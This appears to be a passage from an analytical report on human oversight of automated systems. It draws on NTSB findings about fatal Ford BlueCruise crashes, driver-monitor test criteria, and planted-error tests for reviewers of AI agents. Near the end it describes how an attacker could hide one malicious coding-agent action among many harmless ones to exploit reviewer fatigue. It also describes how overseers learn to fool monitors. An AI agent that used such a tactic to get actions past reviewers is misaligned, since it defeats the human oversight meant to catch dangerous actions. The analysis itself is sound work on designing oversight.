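BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, has both alerts and a camera that follows the driver's eyes. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at night and killed three people. The NTSB found that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

Ford had designed the system's cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. The company worried that the car would otherwise misidentify signs and overpasses as stopped vehicles and brake suddenly in traffic. Ford also told investigators that it wouldn't expect the emergency braking to recognise a stationary vehicle in such conditions. The driver therefore had to spot a stopped car on a dark highway.

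In San Antonio, Texas, on February 24, a 44-year-old man was driving at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone, following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane, for reasons investigators couldn't establish. He could have seen it for about 12 seconds, and another driver had already swerved around it. He hit the Honda and killed its driver.

The Ford had alerted him twice for looking away, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. He spent four of the last five seconds looking at the car's central screen and glanced back at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds each. The monitor recorded him as attentive throughout. It issued an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count.

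In Philadelphia on March 3, a 23-year-old woman was driving at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The crash killed the drivers of both stopped cars. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that the woman's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Ford hadn't designed its driver monitor to detect impairment.

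The monitor recorded her as looking through the windshield for all of the last five seconds. But a picture from its camera showed her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone there. The monitor classed him as looking at the road whether he held the phone upright or sideways.

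These failures matter for the lockout calculation because they follow a pattern. Ford's monitor usually detects people who stare at their laps but often misses those who look up briefly or hold the phone higher. Its engineers could test it on a thousand drivers who look down, find that it detects nearly all of them, and greatly overestimate the share of dangerous drivers it would detect on the road.

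### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB (2026) sent Ford two recommendations for its new vehicles in April. The first is to make the driver monitor add up short distractions over time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. The second is to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to limit speeding. Drivers could switch that braking off. The feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit was optional, and drivers could set it to go up to 20 mph over the limit.

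The board also asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems, and asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds. The board can't order anyone to follow its recommendations.

Ford promised to consider them seriously. In a statement quoted by ArcaMax, the company said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol a key factor in the crashes. The point about alcohol is fair for Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the drunk driver was the man in the stopped Honda, and police found no signs of intoxication in the man overseeing BlueCruise. The lack of defects is also not very reassuring, because a monitor working as designed can still class a person reading a phone as attentive.

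Better monitoring might not have prevented the crashes. According to the trade publication CBT News, the board concluded that they would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise. CBT News also reported that NHTSA had three investigations into the system pending at the time.

### Ratings and rules for driver monitoring

Nine days after the Philadelphia crash, IIHS published its first ratings of how well Level 2 systems guard against misuse. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable (Lexus's Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor. These appear to be the newest such ratings, as IIHS announced no others between May and October 2026.

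The institute's staff covered the camera, looked down, took their hands off the wheel and, in hands-free systems, held a foam block about the size of a phone. They then timed the car's response. To meet the criteria, a system must give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds, and add a third kind or begin slowing the car within 20. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. Only General Motors' system met all the requirements for that last stage.

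Ford's systems met all the requirements for the timing of alerts and very nearly met those for monitoring, but they failed to detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else. The Mach-E was still rated poor overall.

A car at 70 mph travels about 1,000 feet in the 10 seconds that IIHS allows before an alert. Even with Teammate, which gave its first alerts after four seconds, the car would have covered about 400 feet. These alerts can shorten a long lapse, but they can't protect anyone from a hazard that appears two seconds after the driver looks away. The ratings measure how a car responds to staged inattention, not how many crashes the safeguards prevent.

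European requirements are stricter than those in the United States, which has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. UN Regulation 171, under which European countries approve Level 2 systems, requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement and escalate its warnings. The EU separately requires cars to warn distracted drivers, whether or not automation is on. This rule has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026.

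Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings, sets more detailed tests. A carmaker has to meet the legal rules to sell a car, but it can ignore Euro NCAP's tests if it accepts a lower rating. The table compares Euro NCAP's criteria, as the NTSB describes them, with the monitors in the two crashed Fords.

| | The crashed Fords | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away continuously | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
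| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected |

A monitor that met these criteria would probably have detected the phone in Philadelphia. The San Antonio case is less clear. The NTSB calculated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Each of his two alerts followed at least five seconds of looking away, so he could have reached the 10-second total by the second alert, 8 seconds before the crash. But looking at the road for two seconds between the alerts would have reset the count, and the NTSB doesn't report whether he did. The three-second rule would have interrupted his long looks away from the road sooner.

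### Keeping drivers involved in the steering

A carmaker can also try to prevent drivers from losing attention. IIHS wants lane centring to stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections. If it switches off each time, as it does with General Motors' Super Cruise and both Tesla systems tested, drivers learn to leave the wheel alone.

The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura in which sharing the steering between driver and car made lane centring less precise but kept drivers more engaged. Drivers can feel that the car isn't holding its line perfectly, which discourages them from relying on it too much. This only helps in systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise also accepted small steering corrections, but neither driver was using this ability as intended before the crash.

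Shared steering makes a car feel slightly worse. Customers may well prefer a smoother car, so a carmaker has little reason to adopt shared steering unless its rivals do too or a regulator requires it.

### Planted errors

With software, a company can test directly whether an overseer catches errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving an overseer who misses one a break, a different task or retraining. In the simplest version, the company plants a harmless imitation of a dangerous command in a permission prompt, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

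Planted errors work very well if the difference between overseers is as large as in the worked example. Suppose each overseer gets five planted errors, and the company flags anyone who misses at least three. A weak overseer, who misses 80% of errors, has a 94% chance of being flagged, well above the 82% needed to make the two standards agree. A careful one, who misses 5%, has about a 0.1% chance.

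Real overseers may be much harder to tell apart. In the code-review experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught about 40% of hidden defects, and the best estimate of the spread in individual catch rates was 11 percentage points. With five planted errors per person, each measured catch rate would have a standard error of about 22 points, so the ranking would be mostly luck. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take almost 100 planted errors per person. Permission prompts present a different problem. Anthropic's testers missed so many dangerous commands that locking out everyone who failed would leave a company with few overseers.

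Planted errors might also help overseers pay attention, since they would have something to find and could learn how well they did. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught more defects once they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. But planting a few errors may still leave errors too rare. Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed 30% of cancers when about 1% of their cases were cancers. If an AI makes one harmful error per 1,000 actions, someone would have to plant nine more just to reach about 1%.

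A hospital has to be more careful than a software company. If it tests a radiologist by removing a real finding from a patient's draft report and the radiologist doesn't notice, the patient may go untreated unless the hospital corrects the report in time. It would be safer to add an old X-ray with a known diagnosis to the radiologist's workload, along with an AI draft that leaves the disease out. Evans and colleagues similarly mixed known cases into radiologists' ordinary work. The hospital would still have to mark the case so that no other doctor acts on it, and pay for the time spent reading it.

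### Training and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend training people to question fluent output, having them regularly do the work without AI, and moving them between tasks before they tire. Their position paper doesn't test whether these measures reduce missed errors.

Other evidence gives little reason to rely on instruction alone. Urging people to concentrate had no effect in vigilance experiments, and simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor. It says drivers' ignorance of what the system could do was not a factor in any of its Level 2 investigations, although it couldn't establish how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise.

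Specific information about the AI's blind spots might be more useful. Ford's manual didn't warn drivers that, above 65 mph, the cruise control wouldn't slow for stationary vehicles. A driver who knows this has a better reason to look up than one who has only been told to pay attention. Marketing and design can also mislead people about what a system can do. In an IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, the share of owners comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer.

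Breaks and rotation have better support, since in vigilance experiments a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline in performance. But they can only keep people as good as they are when fresh. If fatigue explains the whole decline among Anthropic's testers, perfect rotation would keep their catch rate at about 17% instead of the 5% it fell to, and they would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands.

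Changing who oversees the system may help with other failures. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer not be someone who benefits from approving the output. A developer who wants the agent to finish its task has a reason to approve its commands, so a company could send the most dangerous ones to a colleague for approval instead.

### Limits on how much people have to approve

If each request makes the next one less likely to get a careful look, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation of a coding agent. A language model scores how risky each proposed action is, and every action above a chosen score goes to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first and then gets worse. After *n* reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

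1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*), but never more than 1 or less than 0.2,

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews and 20% from the 65th onward. Turan found the share of actions to send for review that lets the fewest dangerous ones through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
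|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

None of these figures measures how real people behave. The only human judgments in the paper are Turan's own labels, which classify 125 actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden. The paper's three reviewers, who agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, were a language model playing different characters. Turan chose the fatigue formula instead of fitting it to data, and says that the main result follows from it.

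The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of harmless actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. These results also depend on the assumed formula.

The idea is plausible, but the benefit depends on how well people perform when they are fresh. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers started out blocking about 17% of dangerous commands. Suppose a limit on prompts keeps a developer at 17% instead of 5%, but a tenth of dangerous commands no longer produce a prompt. The developer then blocks about 15% of all dangerous commands, which is three times as many as a tired developer would block but still lets 85% through. In Yan's short experiment, people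 who received fewer prompts did no better. A limit on prompts therefore needs a good automatic check for the commands people no longer see.

### False alarms, surveillance and gaming

A monitor will sometimes lock out careful people. If the one in the worked example wrongly locked out 5% of careful overseers, more than a third of the activity it stopped would be theirs. Working without the AI, they would cause about seven more harms per million actions, far fewer than the 45 the monitor prevents. The monitor would have to lock out a third of all careful overseers to cancel its benefit, assuming everyone causes 0.2 harms per 1,000 actions unaided. Annoyance is likely to become a problem long before that, because people who get constant false alarms may stop taking real alarms seriously.

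Monitoring also means watching people closely. A car can alert or lock out a driver without sending data to anyone, but a carmaker that wants to study its weakest drivers needs records. Ford asks drivers to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, then lets them opt out without losing the feature. That protects privacy, but drivers who opt out may differ from those who don't. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could reuse monitoring data to judge employees' performance. Someone whose job depends on catching planted errors has a strong reason to learn what they look like, and may get better at spotting planted errors but not real ones.

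Drivers already learn to satisfy the monitor. Those in the month-long Autopilot study did so by answering its warnings faster. A rule that locks people out for the rest of the drive would also do little to stop George McGee's trick of shifting briefly into park, if that counts as ending the drive. This is one reason to prefer the week-long suspension that the experts in his case proposed.

Overseers who learn to fool a monitor can undo much of its benefit. Suppose half of the weak overseers it used to catch learn to do this. The monitor then locks out 37.5% of weak overseers instead of 75%, and the average for the worst-overseen tenth of activity rises from 0.25 to 0.54 harms per 1,000 actions. The number of lockouts also falls by half, which the maker could easily mistake for overseers paying more attention.
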